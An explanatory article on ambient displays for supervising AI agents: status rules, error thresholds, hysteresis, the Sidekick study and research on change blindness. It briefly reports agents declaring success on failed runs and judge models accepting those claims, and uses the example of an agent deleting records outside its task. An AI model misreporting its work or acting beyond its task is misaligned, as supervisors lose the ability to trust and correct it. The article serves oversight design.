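# Ambient displays that keep people informed of what AI systems are doing

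## What an ambient status display is and why supervisors need one

An ambient status display continuously shows the state of a system in a form that people can take in at a glance or while attending to something else. It may be a coloured light on a desk, a line of text along the top of a screen, a sound that changes with the load on a machine, or a wall panel that shows the status of a whole operation. Since the 1990s, designers have built such displays for network traffic, campus buses, share prices and the comings and goings of colleagues. A new use is to show the state of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using software tools or machinery. An agent can run for minutes or hours before it has any results to deliver.

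The supervisor, meaning the person responsible for one or more agents, usually has other work to do while they run. Watching an agent from start to finish uses up the hours it could have saved. But if the supervisor walks away, the agent may stall, repeat the same error forty times, or stop at a question that takes ten seconds to answer, and the supervisor may not find out for an hour. Supervisors mainly want a status display to show them when to return to an agent. Office workers had a version of this problem before agents existed. *Clipping Lists and Change Borders* (Matthews, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) describes displays designed to help people stay in the flow of one task, know when to resume another, and pick it up again easily.

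### Four other ways of finding out

The simplest alternative to an ambient display is for the supervisor to ask the agent what it is doing, but the reply covers only that moment. The supervisor also has to remember to ask, which is hardest when other work is going well.

Reading the log, the time-stamped record of the agent's steps, gives far more detail but takes far longer. Some products offer a shortened version. Clubic's October 2026 article *Google transforme Gemini* describes a task list in Google's Gemini app with filters for tasks that are ready, still running or in need of the user. An ambient status display might show the same three states, but the user has to open the Gemini app to see its list.

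With notifications, the system instead sends a message when something happens. But forty minutes without one may mean that the agent is working well, or that it hung before it could send one. A status display has to show something during those forty minutes too.

An approval request stops the agent before a particular action until the supervisor answers. According to Clubic, Google's Spark agent requires confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending a message or making a purchase. This gives the supervisor control over actions listed in advance, but an agent that keeps repeating harmless steps without making progress never triggers a request.

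Interface designers call the first two methods "pull" and notifications "push"; an approval request is a push that also blocks the work. *Informative Keyboard and its Application to Raise Awareness of Smartphone Use* (Domaszewicz, Sienicki and Obirek, 2025) describes a phone keyboard on which the small pop-up over each key changes colour with the amount of recent phone use. The user gets the information while typing, without requesting it (pull) or being interrupted (push). An ambient status display does the same for a supervisor, keeping the information in view so that they can choose when to look.

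### One supervisor, eight agents

In a hypothetical case, one supervisor is responsible for eight agents during an eight-hour shift. The supervisor's own work is on the main screen, and a panel beside it has one tile for each agent.

The eight agents run for a combined 64 hours during the supervisor's eight-hour shift, so a supervisor who did nothing else could watch each one for only an hour. Reading every log once an hour, at two minutes a log, would take 16 minutes a round and 128 minutes in total, more than a quarter of the shift. An agent that stalled at a random moment would still wait half an hour, on average, for the next check. If the supervisor instead glanced at the panel for two seconds every five minutes, the 96 glances would take a little over three minutes in total, and the average wait would fall to two and a half minutes.

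That comparison favors the panel because it assumes that the tiles are accurate, that the supervisor looks every five minutes, and that each glance takes only two seconds. *Incidental Visualizations* (Heitor, Moreira and Gonçalves, 2026) gives reason to doubt the last assumption. Participants played Sudoku and Connect Four in augmented reality, with extra information about the game that was always visible, visible at fixed intervals, visible briefly when relevant, or absent. The brief, well-timed displays informed people about as well as the permanent ones and disrupted them less. Playing two games is very different from working an eight-hour shift, but the finding suggests that a permanently visible panel may distract supervisors from other work. The tiles can also be wrong. If one stays green after an agent stalls, the supervisor won't find out until they next read the log, and a supervisor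 who trusts the panel may have stopped reading logs, which is one form of complacency.

### Supervisory control and situation awareness

Engineers used the term "supervisory control" long before language models existed. It describes an arrangement in which a person sets the goals of a process, a computer runs it from moment to moment, and the person monitors it and steps in when necessary. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT who worked on the idea from the 1960s, divided the person's role into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. A status display supports monitoring, but it improves an intervention only if the supervisor notices the display, understands it, and still has time to act.

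The supervisor needs monitoring to provide situation awareness, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation, such as seeing that the fifth of the eight agents' tiles has turned amber. Level 2 is understanding what they mean, in this case that the agent has stopped because it lacks a password. Level 3 is anticipating what comes next, here that the report due at four o'clock will be late unless somebody supplies the password by three.

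A coloured tile provides the first level and perhaps part of the second. The third usually requires knowing how long the agent has been in this state and how fast it was going before. Few ambient displays show any of this history. Tomitsch, Kappel and colleagues started from 51 research projects in *Towards a Taxonomy for Ambient Information Systems* and found that the vast majority show only the current state.

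### Calm technology

The idea of putting information at the edge of attention goes back to an essay by Weiser and Brown (1995) of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. Their main example is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. Eight feet of plastic string hung from a small electric motor in the ceiling. The motor was connected to a nearby network cable, and each bit of data that passed through the cable made the string twitch slightly. The string twitched every few seconds when the network was quiet and whirled when it was busy, making a noise that could be heard in the surrounding offices.

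Weiser and Brown used the term "calm technology" for technology that moves easily between the periphery and the centre of attention. They defined the periphery as "what we are attuned to without attending to explicitly". A driver, for example, does not listen to the engine but notices at once when it makes an unusual noise. They gave two reasons why such technology is calming. People can be attuned to many more things at the periphery than at the centre, and they gain control over something by bringing it to the centre. Weiser and Brown also cared about who decides when attention shifts. A window between an office and a hallway lets the occupant choose whether to look up, whereas a colleague hanging about nearby in an open-plan office forces the occupant to pay attention.

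The essay argues from examples and reports no measurements, and Weiser and Brown described their own thinking as incomplete. In the examples, the activity itself produces the signal. Traffic on the cable moved the string directly, and an engine makes its own noise, so nobody had to decide what counted as "busy" or "unusual". An AI agent produces text, file changes and calls to other programs, none of which has a natural sound. Some procedure has to classify them as "working" or "stuck" first, and the display can be no better than that procedure. Weiser and Brown also doubted that screens, where most displays for agents appear, suit the purpose at all, because the symbols on them require interpretation and attention.

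### Four design dimensions

By 2006 researchers had built enough of these displays to need a way of comparing them. Pousman and Stasko, in *A Taxonomy of Ambient Information Systems*, ranked 19 systems, from low to high, on four dimensions:

- **Information capacity** is the number of separate pieces of information that the display can show. A bus counts as one piece, or as two if the display gives both its distance in time and its direction.
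- **Notification level** is the degree to which the display is meant to interrupt.
- **Representational fidelity** is the closeness of the picture to the thing. A photograph or a measuring instrument ranks high, a drawing or metaphor lower, and an arbitrary code such as red for danger lowest.
- **Aesthetic emphasis** is the weight that the designers gave to looks. It is not a verdict on whether they succeeded.

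These dimensions involve trade-offs. Lamps, fountains and other physical objects tended to be handsome but showed a single piece of information, while screens showed ten to twenty but were designed with less attention to appearance. Pousman and Stasko thought that readability and learning limit a display to 25 or 30 pieces at once. On the panel with eight agents, showing each agent's state and time in that state takes 16 pieces. Adding each agent's task name and money spent brings the total to 32, which exceeds that limit.

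Tomitsch and colleagues objected that four dimensions leave out too much, notably modality (whether the display works by sight, sound, touch, smell or movement), and proposed nine dimensions instead. The shorter list is easier to remember, and modality can be considered separately.

### Notification levels

The second dimension, notification level, matters most to a supervisor, and its scale comes from earlier work. Matthews, Dey and colleagues (2004) wrote a software toolkit for peripheral displays that reduces raw input to something simpler, assigns the result a notification level, and changes the display accordingly. Reading notes on the EQUIS Lab Wiki mention one of their examples, a motion monitor that replaces a video stream with a colour for the amount of activity. More important information gets a higher level and should take up more of the user's awareness.

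The scale has five levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the eight agents.

| Level | What the display does when the data change | Example | On the supervisor's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Nothing | Apple's Dashboard, a pane that users had to call up with a key | An agent completes one small step of many |
| Change blind | Changes too gently for people to notice the change itself | Ambient Orb, a glowing ball whose colour follows a figure such as a share index | Progress goes from 40 to 45 per cent |
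| Make aware | Changes visibly, without breaking into other work | Bus Mobile, when the last bus of the day approaches | An agent finishes its task |
| Interrupt | Breaks into other work, for instance by flashing or beeping | Scope and Sideshow, two displays for the computer desktop | An agent cannot go on without an answer |
| Demand action | Keeps up the signal until the user responds | A window that the user has to dismiss, also in Scope and Sideshow | An agent starts deleting records outside its task |

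Pousman and Stasko use slightly different names, calling the top level "demand attention" and replacing the bottom one with "user poll", for displays such as Dashboard that people have to summon. The term "change blind" comes from the fact that people often miss even large changes in a scene. In *Change Blind Information Display for Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, Intille wanted to exploit this with software that would update the screens in a room while disturbing the people there as little as possible. Updating unnoticed is ideal for a weather display but would be a fault in one that reports a stalled agent.

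A display's level on this scale reflects what its designer intended. Pousman and Stasko say they did not separate displays that had proved unobtrusive in experiments from displays that were only claimed to be. A "make aware" rating therefore doesn't establish that a display makes supervisors aware, which has to be tested.

A deeper problem with applying this work to agents is that its definitions limit ambient displays to information that can wait. Pousman and Stasko call such information "important but not critical", and Domaszewicz and colleagues assume that users of their keyboard can miss a message without serious harm. That assumption does not hold for an agent with access to a payment system. A supervisor's panel has to stay at the lower notification levels for most of the shift, but move to the top two when a state cannot wait. It then issues an alert, a signal meant to pull attention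 away from other work. Few of the 19 systems could do this. If a panel issues alerts too often, people develop alert fatigue and stop responding.

### Android Halo

The best-known consumer design of this kind is Google's Android Halo, a small display at the top of the phone screen designed to show what an agent is working on, whichever app is open. Google previewed it in May 2026 in *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo*, saying it would work with Gemini Spark and other supported agents and arrive "later this year". Halo is also meant to be a notification channel. Sharma (2026), in *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work*, quoted Sameer Samat, Google's president of Android, as saying that agents would use the display to ask the user questions and present results.

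It is doubtful that Android Halo has shipped. In July, *The more we learn about Android Halo, the more worried I become* (Triggs, 2026) still described it as upcoming. By November, Pixel 10 phones in the United States, Britain and India could already book rides and order groceries in the background, according to Financial Express' *Google November 2026 Pixel Drop* (2026), and *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that Google had stopped charging for its leading agent. Yet Halo is missing from the seven features in Google's *December Android Drop* and from the changes to Android 17 listed in Engadget's *December's Android Drop brings Tap to Share and ASL transcription*. Google may still have released it quietly on a few models.

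The preview also left a gap in the design, because Google mentioned progress without explaining how the phone would distinguish an agent that is making progress from one that has stopped. Google said Halo becomes active when the agent takes on a task, goes into live mode, or sends a message, and an agent that has hung does none of these.

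## How an agent's activity is turned into a displayed status

An agent filling in a spreadsheet produces many small events, such as taking a screenshot, clicking cell D7, typing 65 and pressing Enter. A procedure called a status rule reduces these events to the single word or colour that a supervisor needs when glancing at a panel. Software collects the events, assesses whether each step went well, combines the recent assessments, assigns one of a few states, and refreshes the display. Every stage discards information, and a mistake at any stage can leave the display green when the agent is broken.

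### Collecting events

Agents from different makers record their activity differently, if at all. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format in which any agent could send short messages to a status server, which would pass each change on to a dashboard. The proposal is a first draft that no standards body has endorsed, so it shows how engineers approach the problem but is not evidence of what works.

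In the draft, agents report each change of state as it happens. If the server polled them at intervals instead, an error that came and went between two polls would never appear, and a crashed agent could not respond. The messages contain states but no prompts or replies. This keeps confidential text off the server, but it also means nobody can tell from the messages alone whether the agent typed the right number.

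An agent with nothing new to report still sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that serves only to show that the agent and its connection still work. Each agent declares an interval of 1 to 300 seconds, and the server marks the agent "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals without a message, which is 25 seconds for a ten-second heartbeat. The extra interval and a half allows for one lost signal and some network delay.

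### Judging each step

Using fixed rules, such as the heartbeat timeout, takes the least computation of any way to judge an agent's activity. Gosmar and colleagues add an optional rule for agents that still send heartbeats after their work has stopped. The agent keeps a counter that goes up with every completed step, such as a call to a model or a tool. If the counter does not change for longer than a period the agent declared in advance, the server marks the agent "stalled". Tasks waiting for approval or an answer are exempt.

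This rule detects an agent that hangs but not one that clicks the same dead button forty times, because each click counts as a completed step and advances the counter. Another rule could flag identical actions in the log. But no general rule can check whether 65 is the right value for cell D7. Somebody would have to write a check for that spreadsheet.

A second AI model can judge whether an agent's action worked, without a check written for the task. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype display for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. After each action, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compares screenshots from before and after it and assesses whether the result matches the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. If it doesn't, the action counts as an error. Most errors were actions that left the screen unchanged or led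 to the wrong place.

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't work well when a page is still loading. *EchoPath* (2026), a system that gives agents a replayable memory, checks each step and assigns one of four outcomes: succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. "Pending" means the operation still seems to be settling, and "blocked" covers an unchanged screen, the wrong window or a permission dialog. A step counts as "succeeded" only if the expected result is visible in the second screenshot or proven by other evidence, which does not include an icon showing that a program is running.

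The Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025) tested how reliably models judge an agent's steps, using 346 steps that people had labelled as helping or harming the task. The best method required several differently prompted judgements to agree unanimously. It was right 81.7 per cent of the time when it called a step correct and 85.1 per cent of the time when it called one wrong. The team picked difficult steps, so routine clicks may be easier to judge. But it also left out most redundant steps, which make up much of what a stuck agent produces, because they were hard to identify reliably.

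*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge each step taken by agents that use tools. The models were biased towards positive labels. They also had trouble telling harmless exploration from error, which could turn the light yellow while an agent is only looking for the right menu.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same leniency in verdicts on complete runs. It tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labelled runs. On the 284 hardest, the best model scored below 70 per cent and the average was 52, close to chance. The most common error was accepting a run in which the agent had declared success but failed. The models relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. Judging a long run is harder than judging one click, and newer models may do better. But leniency is the more dangerous bias for a status display, because failed runs still show as green.

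One remedy is to be stricter about evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates "asserted" evidence, such as an agent's message that it has finished, from "attested" evidence, such as the contents of the saved file. Only attested evidence can establish that a requirement has been met, and the system can decline to give a verdict. A model judging from screenshots wrongly passed 27.9 per cent of failed desktop runs, compared with 13.9 per cent for VeriCUA. On Android phone tasks, the figures were 15.4 and 7.7 per cent. VeriCUA gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, which a panel could show as grey. It checks a run only after the agent has stopped, so a live display could adopt its rules of evidence but not the whole procedure.

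The remaining source is the agent's own account. *ADEPTS*, a design framework from Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), includes the principle that an agent should track its progress and show its status. An outside observer may see that an agent has stopped, but usually only the agent can report that it needs a password or a choice between two dates. Claims of success deserve less trust, as the false successes in OSReward show. Gosmar and colleagues let an agent report that it is idle, busy or in need of input, but only the server may report it as unreachable or stalled. If a second agent reports repeated timeouts when calling the first, the server keeps both agents' reports, and dashboards should highlight the disagreement.

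### Counting errors in a row

One failed click means little, since agents often recover by themselves, so a status rule needs a threshold for how much trouble changes the displayed state. Sidekick counts consecutive errors. Its display starts green, then turns yellow at the fourth error in a row, orange at the seventh and red at the ninth, when Sidekick also pauses the agent. Chang and colleagues chose these thresholds based on the error patterns they saw while developing the prototype.

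The rule works well for an agent that suddenly gets completely stuck, but badly for one that fails most of the time. Suppose an agent repeatedly fails three steps and then succeeds at one. A count of consecutive errors goes 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and never exceeds three. After 100 steps, the agent has made 75 errors and the display has been green throughout. This is a false all-clear, a display that shows normal operation while something is wrong.

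An agent that fails eight of every nine steps never reaches red, so Sidekick would never pause it. Its display would go through yellow and orange, then return to green with each success. A supervisor who glanced at it at a random moment would see green about four times in nine. Chang and colleagues mention "accumulated errors" in their discussion, so their software may be stricter than the rule they describe.

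A lenient judge makes a consecutive count worse, because each error it misses resets the count to zero. Suppose that every step fails and the judge catches each failure with probability *r*, independently of the others. The average number of steps before it catches *n* failures in a row is

(1 − *rⁿ*) / ((1 − *r*) × *rⁿ*).

With a perfect judge, the display turns red after nine steps. If the judge catches 85 per cent of failures, this takes 22 steps on average, and at 70 per cent it takes 79. Real misses are probably not independent, since a model that misreads a screen once may well misread it again. A judge that repeatedly accepts the same failed click would keep the display green indefinitely.

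### Error rates over a sliding window

The usual alternative is to count how many recent steps failed, whether or not the failures were consecutive. For example, the display could turn yellow when at least six of the last twelve steps failed and red when at least nine did. The table compares this invented rule with Sidekick's thresholds, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

| What the agent does | Errors in a row (Sidekick's thresholds) | Errors among the last 12 steps (yellow from 6, red from 9) |
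|---|---|---|
| Fails every step | Yellow at step 4, red at step 9 | Yellow at step 6, red at step 9 |
| Fails three steps of every four | Always green | Yellow at step 7, red at step 11 |
| Fails eight steps, then makes no more errors | Green after 1 good step | Green after 7 good steps |
| Works normally, but one step in five fails at random | Yellow or worse 0.16% of the time | Yellow or worse 1.9% of the time |

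The window detects an agent that fails three of every four steps, and it is less affected by a judge that misses some failures. If every step fails and the judge detects 85 per cent of failures, the window turns red within twelve steps about nine times out of ten.

But the window rule gives its first warning of a complete breakdown two steps later than the other rule and keeps showing yellow after the agent has recovered. It also raises about twelve times as many false warnings when the agent is working normally. Over 1,000 steps, that agent's display would be yellow or worse for about 19 steps instead of one or two. Higher thresholds would reduce the false warnings but delay the real ones. A longer window would give a steadier estimate of the error rate but take longer to clear. A designer can also run both rules and show the more severe status, which gives the earliest warnings but also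 the most false ones.

Counting steps also can't reveal that an agent has hung in the middle of an action, because the agent takes no more steps. Under Sidekick's published rule, the error count and the colour would both stay the same. Detecting a hang requires a time limit, such as the stall rule Gosmar and colleagues propose. They recommend setting the limit separately for each agent and, where useful, for each type of task, since generating images can take much longer than producing text.

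### Hysteresis

A display with a single threshold can flicker. Suppose the number of errors in the window goes 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3. If six or more means yellow and five or fewer means green, the colour changes six times in nine readings. Each change may draw the supervisor's eye, although the agent's condition has hardly changed.

Hysteresis means using a higher threshold for entering a state than for leaving it. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works this way. If the display enters yellow at six errors but leaves it only at three, the same sequence produces two changes, one into yellow and one out. Yellow then lasts two steps past the final dip below six, where it would otherwise have ended. The agent in the table that fails eight steps and recovers needs nine good steps to return to green instead of seven.

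Sidekick's published rule has no hysteresis, so a single successful action turns the display from orange back to green. A designer could instead make the display wait for three successful actions in a row before returning to green. Red doesn't flicker, because the agent has been paused and a person has to act.

### Learning what "stuck" looks like

A small trained model can replace the error count. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) had a cheap agent do most of the work and switched to a stronger, more expensive one when the score from a "stuck monitor" reached a threshold. The monitor is a compact text classifier that scores how likely the agent is to be stuck, based on its last few actions and the reasons it gave for them, without any screenshots. The same score could drive a coloured light.

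On test data, 91 per cent of the monitor's "stuck" verdicts were correct, and it found 92 per cent of the stuck stretches. Those are good figures for a model that needs little enough compute to run at every step. However, the correct answers came from a larger language model, so the test measures agreement with that model, not with people. Wei and colleagues mention hysteresis in their introduction, but their switching formula uses a single threshold on the latest score.

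Stuck agents tend to repeat themselves, which makes them relatively easy to detect. "Silent semantic drift", as Wei and colleagues call it, is much harder to detect. For example, an agent can open the wrong customer's record and then fill in every field neatly. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, and a check against the agent's current subgoal would pass them all.

To catch drift, the system has to compare the work with the original task from time to time. A second classifier flags "milestones", the steps that seem to complete a meaningful part of the job. At each one, a stronger model receives the task description, the actions since the last milestone, and screenshots from the start and end of that period. It assesses whether the agent is advancing and whether the screen matches what the user wanted. The milestone classifier was much less accurate than the stuck monitor. Only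 59 per cent of the steps it flagged were real milestones, and it missed 35 per cent of the real milestones.

Even so, the two monitors together did better than checks at regular intervals. On a set of desktop tasks, the agents succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time at a cost of 5 cents a task, compared with 55.1 per cent and 7 cents for the best fixed interval. On web tasks, the success rates were 58.8 and 52.5 per cent. The web tasks took only about ten steps, so a check every few steps could easily come too early or too late. The signals are therefore good enough for deciding when to call a stronger model, but the experiment did not test whether they would help a supervisor.

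### Choosing a state and refreshing the display

The draft by Gosmar and colleagues has 48 named states in five independent groups, which cover whether the agent is running, how healthy it is, what stage its task has reached, whose turn it is in a conversation, and whether somebody has restricted it. An agent can be running, slowed by a supplier's usage limit and waiting for approval, all at once. A tile with one colour can show only one of these facts, so the status rule needs an order of priority.

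For a supervisor with other work to do, it makes sense to rank states that need a person above those the agent may recover from alone. Waiting for approval would then rank above reaching the usage limit. An error count cannot produce this ranking, because an agent waiting for an answer makes no errors. Under Sidekick's rule, the waiting agent would keep the colour it had before it stopped, usually green.

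A few words can distinguish states that share a colour. In *Calm Agent* (2026), each active task appears as a small pill at the edge of the screen, with a label, a status and a button for the main action. The system checks the outcome of each request and updates the task's state. If the agent lacks essential information, the interface shows what the user has to supply.

The display always lags somewhat behind the agent because software can't judge a step until it finishes. Wei and colleagues measured 6.4 seconds per request for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the agent in Sidekick. At that speed, four failed steps take about 26 seconds and nine take almost a minute, not counting the time to judge them. The model's desktop tasks averaged 25 steps, so an agent would have wasted more than a third of a typical run by the time Sidekick showed red.

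### The Sidekick experiment

Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick with 30 people recruited at their institution, whose average age was 22.6. They did two-digit additions and subtractions in a browser while an agent copied scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. The researchers instructed the agent to fill each column and then introduce two random errors, so that participants had a reason to check its work.

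A correct entry earned three points and a wrong one cost twelve, while each arithmetic answer was worth one point either way. Correcting an agent's error therefore gained 15 points, as much as 15 correct sums. Each person worked through eight sessions of eight minutes, two in each of four conditions:

- **Manual:** the participant did both tasks without an agent.
- **Chat:** the agent's messages appeared in an ordinary chat window behind the browser.
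- **Peripheral text:** a small window that stayed in view added one-sentence summaries of what the agent was doing, in a colour that never changed.
- **Sidekick:** the small window had summaries, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and the changing colour. On returning to the agent, participants also got a spoken summary with a visual replay of its actions. While they watched it work, speech, sound effects and on-screen markers accompanied its actions.

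The averages below come from statistical models that adjust for session order. For every measure except workload, the figures for the three agent conditions are also adjusted for each participant's performance in the manual sessions.

| | Manual | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
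| Errors left in the spreadsheet | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds of monitoring per switch | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Perceived workload | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

Sidekick clearly beat peripheral text on total score. Its 14-point lead over plain chat was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), so the experiment does not establish that Sidekick improves overall performance over the chat window that most products already have. The evidence is stronger for the spreadsheet alone, where participants using Sidekick scored significantly higher than with chat and left significantly fewer errors, about half as many. Their arithmetic was not measurably worse.

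Most of Sidekick's gain over chat comes from how the spreadsheets were scored. Participants left 1.2 fewer errors with Sidekick than with chat, which accounts for up to 18 of the 19.5 points between the spreadsheet scores. The advantage would have been smaller with a milder penalty for wrong entries. Chang and colleagues set the penalty at twelve points because participants in pilot studies overlooked errors when it was lower.

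The differences in switching and monitoring time were not significant. Chang and colleagues conclude that Sidekick helped people without demanding more of their attention, which is consistent with these results. It may have demanded less, since each visit to the agent was a third shorter than with chat, but 30 participants were too few to establish this. Participants found all three agent conditions less demanding than working alone, with no significant differences among the three. One participant remarked that checking the agent becomes a task of its own.

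Peripheral text did no better than chat, even though it kept the agent's status constantly in view. Unlike chat, it also did not significantly beat working without an agent. One participant said the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to read the text while calculating. A permanent window whose appearance never changes may reassure people without informing them, which could be worse than having no window. But one participant found that the richer display split their attention, preferred plain chat, and asked for a simple colour cue on demand.

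The experiment cannot show which part of Sidekick helped, because the condition combined colour, thumbnails, speech, replay and the automatic pause. Twenty-one participants said that the colours showed the agent's state clearly. However, the planted errors were two wrong numbers at random places in a column of 16, which would rarely cause four failed actions in a row. Under the published thresholds, the display would normally have stayed green while the agent entered the wrong numbers.

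The colour may have helped with other problems, such as the agent losing sight of the reference table. The replay is more likely to have helped with the wrong numbers, and one participant described using it to check the cell the agent had just finished. In their introduction, Chang and colleagues credit the summaries with reducing errors, but they emphasise the colour cues when they discuss the results. A fifth condition, with peripheral text and a changing colour but no speech, replay or thumbnails, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

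## What people notice at the edge of attention

A supervisor looking at a spreadsheet on another screen can miss a tile turning amber, even if it changes at the right moment. Whether they notice depends on what changed, where the panel is, what they were expecting, and what their eyes were doing at the time. Most of the measurements come from pilots and people using military map displays, who, like supervisors of agents, have to keep track of changing information while doing something else.

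### What peripheral vision can detect

People see sharply only in a small central patch of the visual field, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. Outside it, in peripheral vision, they lose fine detail first and then the ability to tell similar colours apart. A supervisor who is typing cannot read words on a panel well off to one side, and will struggle to tell a small tick from a small cross there, or amber from orange.

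Peripheral vision is much better at registering that something has happened than at identifying what it was. Sarter explains in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that it readily picks up motion and changes in brightness, which can draw the eyes without any decision to look. Motion is easier to detect there than a change of colour or shape. A tile that lights up from dark is therefore easier to notice peripherally than one that changes from green to an equally bright amber.

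Sarter also notes that under stress or a heavy workload, people take in information from a narrower area, an effect called tunnel vision, although pilots and others with long practice at dividing their attention seem to suffer less from it. Sarter adds that a signal attracts much less attention against a moving background of similar colour. A desktop with a video call and three chat windows may well be such a background.

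In *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, Durlach and Chen (2003) measured which changes people notice on a real army map system. Eighteen students watched a map that showed their own position and at most one other icon, and clicked a bar whenever they noticed a change. They noticed every icon that appeared or disappeared, and nearly always noticed a change of colour. They caught about 90 per cent of the increases in a small message counter but took almost eight seconds, compared with 1.5 to 3.5 seconds for other changes. When one vehicle symbol replaced another of similar shape, they noticed only 53 per cent of the time. They missed more than a quarter of short movements near the edge of the map.

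Conditions were favourable, since the map was almost empty and viewers knew to expect changes. Even so, the results count against using a rising number or a set of small, similar icons, both common ways to show an agent's status.

### Change blindness

A change normally produces a brief flicker that attracts the eye. If it happens during an eye movement or a blink, the viewer misses the flicker and may not notice the change. Psychologists call this change blindness. *A Literature Review of Inattentional and Change Blindness in Transportation* (Hannon, 2009) distinguishes it from inattentional blindness, in which the change happens in full view but the person is attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, people counting basketball passes in a video failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk into the game and thump their chest.

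Without the flicker, the viewer has to compare the present scene with a memory of the earlier one. St. John and Smallman argue in *Getting Back Up to Speed* (2006) that this usually fails because people store only the details they need at the time. If objects have moved, the viewer must also match the present objects to the earlier ones.

Computer work creates these conditions all the time. Durlach and Chen periodically gave their students a second job, such as sending a message, that opened windows over parts of the map. When an icon changed during the job or just as its last window closed, the students noticed only about half the time. A supervisor could likewise miss a tile that changes just as they close an email.

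DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) studied the problem with tasks from naval command centres in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*. Their display had eight objects, the same as the number of tiles on the supervisor's panel. On nearly a third of trials, participants needed two or more attempts to pick out the object that had changed. On 15 per cent of trials, they made three wrong choices and then did no better than guessing.

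Simultaneous changes are even harder to notice. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people watching a military map noticed a change 79.6 per cent of the time when it occurred alone and 69.3 per cent when two others happened at the same time. They noticed all three only 37 per cent of the time. Several agents can fail together, for instance when a service they share goes down, and a supervisor who has spotted one amber tile may not look for the others. Participants were also worse at noticing disappearances than appearances, so removing a crashed agent's tile is a bad way to report the crash.

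St. John and Smallman describe experiments in which people monitoring aircraft on a map, without software to point out changes, missed up to 48 per cent of the significant changes that occurred during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. They missed 30 per cent even while they were watching. People also overestimate their ability to detect changes and underestimate how much automatic detection would help them, so a supervisor's confidence that they would notice a problem is weak evidence that they would.

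A status panel has an important advantage over these maps because the supervisor can read the present state without remembering the last one. An aircraft that has turned towards a ship looks normal unless the viewer remembers its earlier course, whereas an amber tile means trouble whatever colour it was before, and the present state stays visible for the next glance. The miss rates from map displays therefore probably overstate the problem for a few large tiles with fixed colours. They apply more directly to progress bars, counters and scrolling lists, where the same reading can be good or bad depending on what the display showed ten minutes earlier.

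### The SEEV model

A tile that stays amber still needs somebody to look at it. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of where people look, known as SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots. They write the probability of attending to an area as

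P(area) = *s*·S − *ef*·EF + *ex*·EX + *v*·V.

The capital letters describe the area and the small letters are weights, which express how strongly each property influences the person. Gore and colleagues score the four properties as follows:

- Salience (S) applies only while something is happening in the area. It is 1 for a change that makes nothing brighter, 2 for one that does, 3 if the object also moves, and 4 for repeated flashing.
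- Effort (EF) is the angle between the area and the point where the person is now looking, divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy (EX) reflects how often things change there. The analyst chooses none, low, moderate or high, which count as 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1.
- Value (V) is the importance of each current task multiplied by the area's relevance to it, added up over all the tasks.

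Consider a supervisor whose own work has an importance of 0.8 and whose agents have an importance of 0.2. The main screen changes constantly and matters only to the supervisor's own work. The panel changes seldom and matters only to the agents. It could stand beside the main screen, 15 degrees from where the supervisor is looking, or hang on a side wall at 75 degrees. With every weight set to 1, the scores are:

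| | Main screen | Panel beside the screen | Panel on the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Expectancy | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Value | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total while nothing happens | 1.80 | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| Total when a tile changes colour only | – | 1.37 | 0.70 |
| Total when a tile also gets brighter | – | 2.37 | 1.70 |
| Total when a tile flashes | – | 4.37 | 3.70 |

A change of colour alone does not outscore the main screen from either position. A brighter tile outscores it from the desk but falls just short from the wall, and a flashing tile outscores it from both. The totals are not probabilities as they stand, since they can be negative or greater than 1, and different weights would change the order. The salience scores also don't account for how poorly people see colour far from the centre of gaze. But the example shows that moving a panel can matter as much as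 redesigning its tiles.

The expectancy term creates a problem for panels that cover reliable agents. If the tiles almost never change, expectancy drops to zero, and the total for the quiet panel beside the screen falls from 0.37 to 0.03. The supervisor gradually stops looking, so nobody is watching when the first serious fault occurs. A designer could add lively progress animations to attract more glances, but these would draw attention away from the supervisor's own work.

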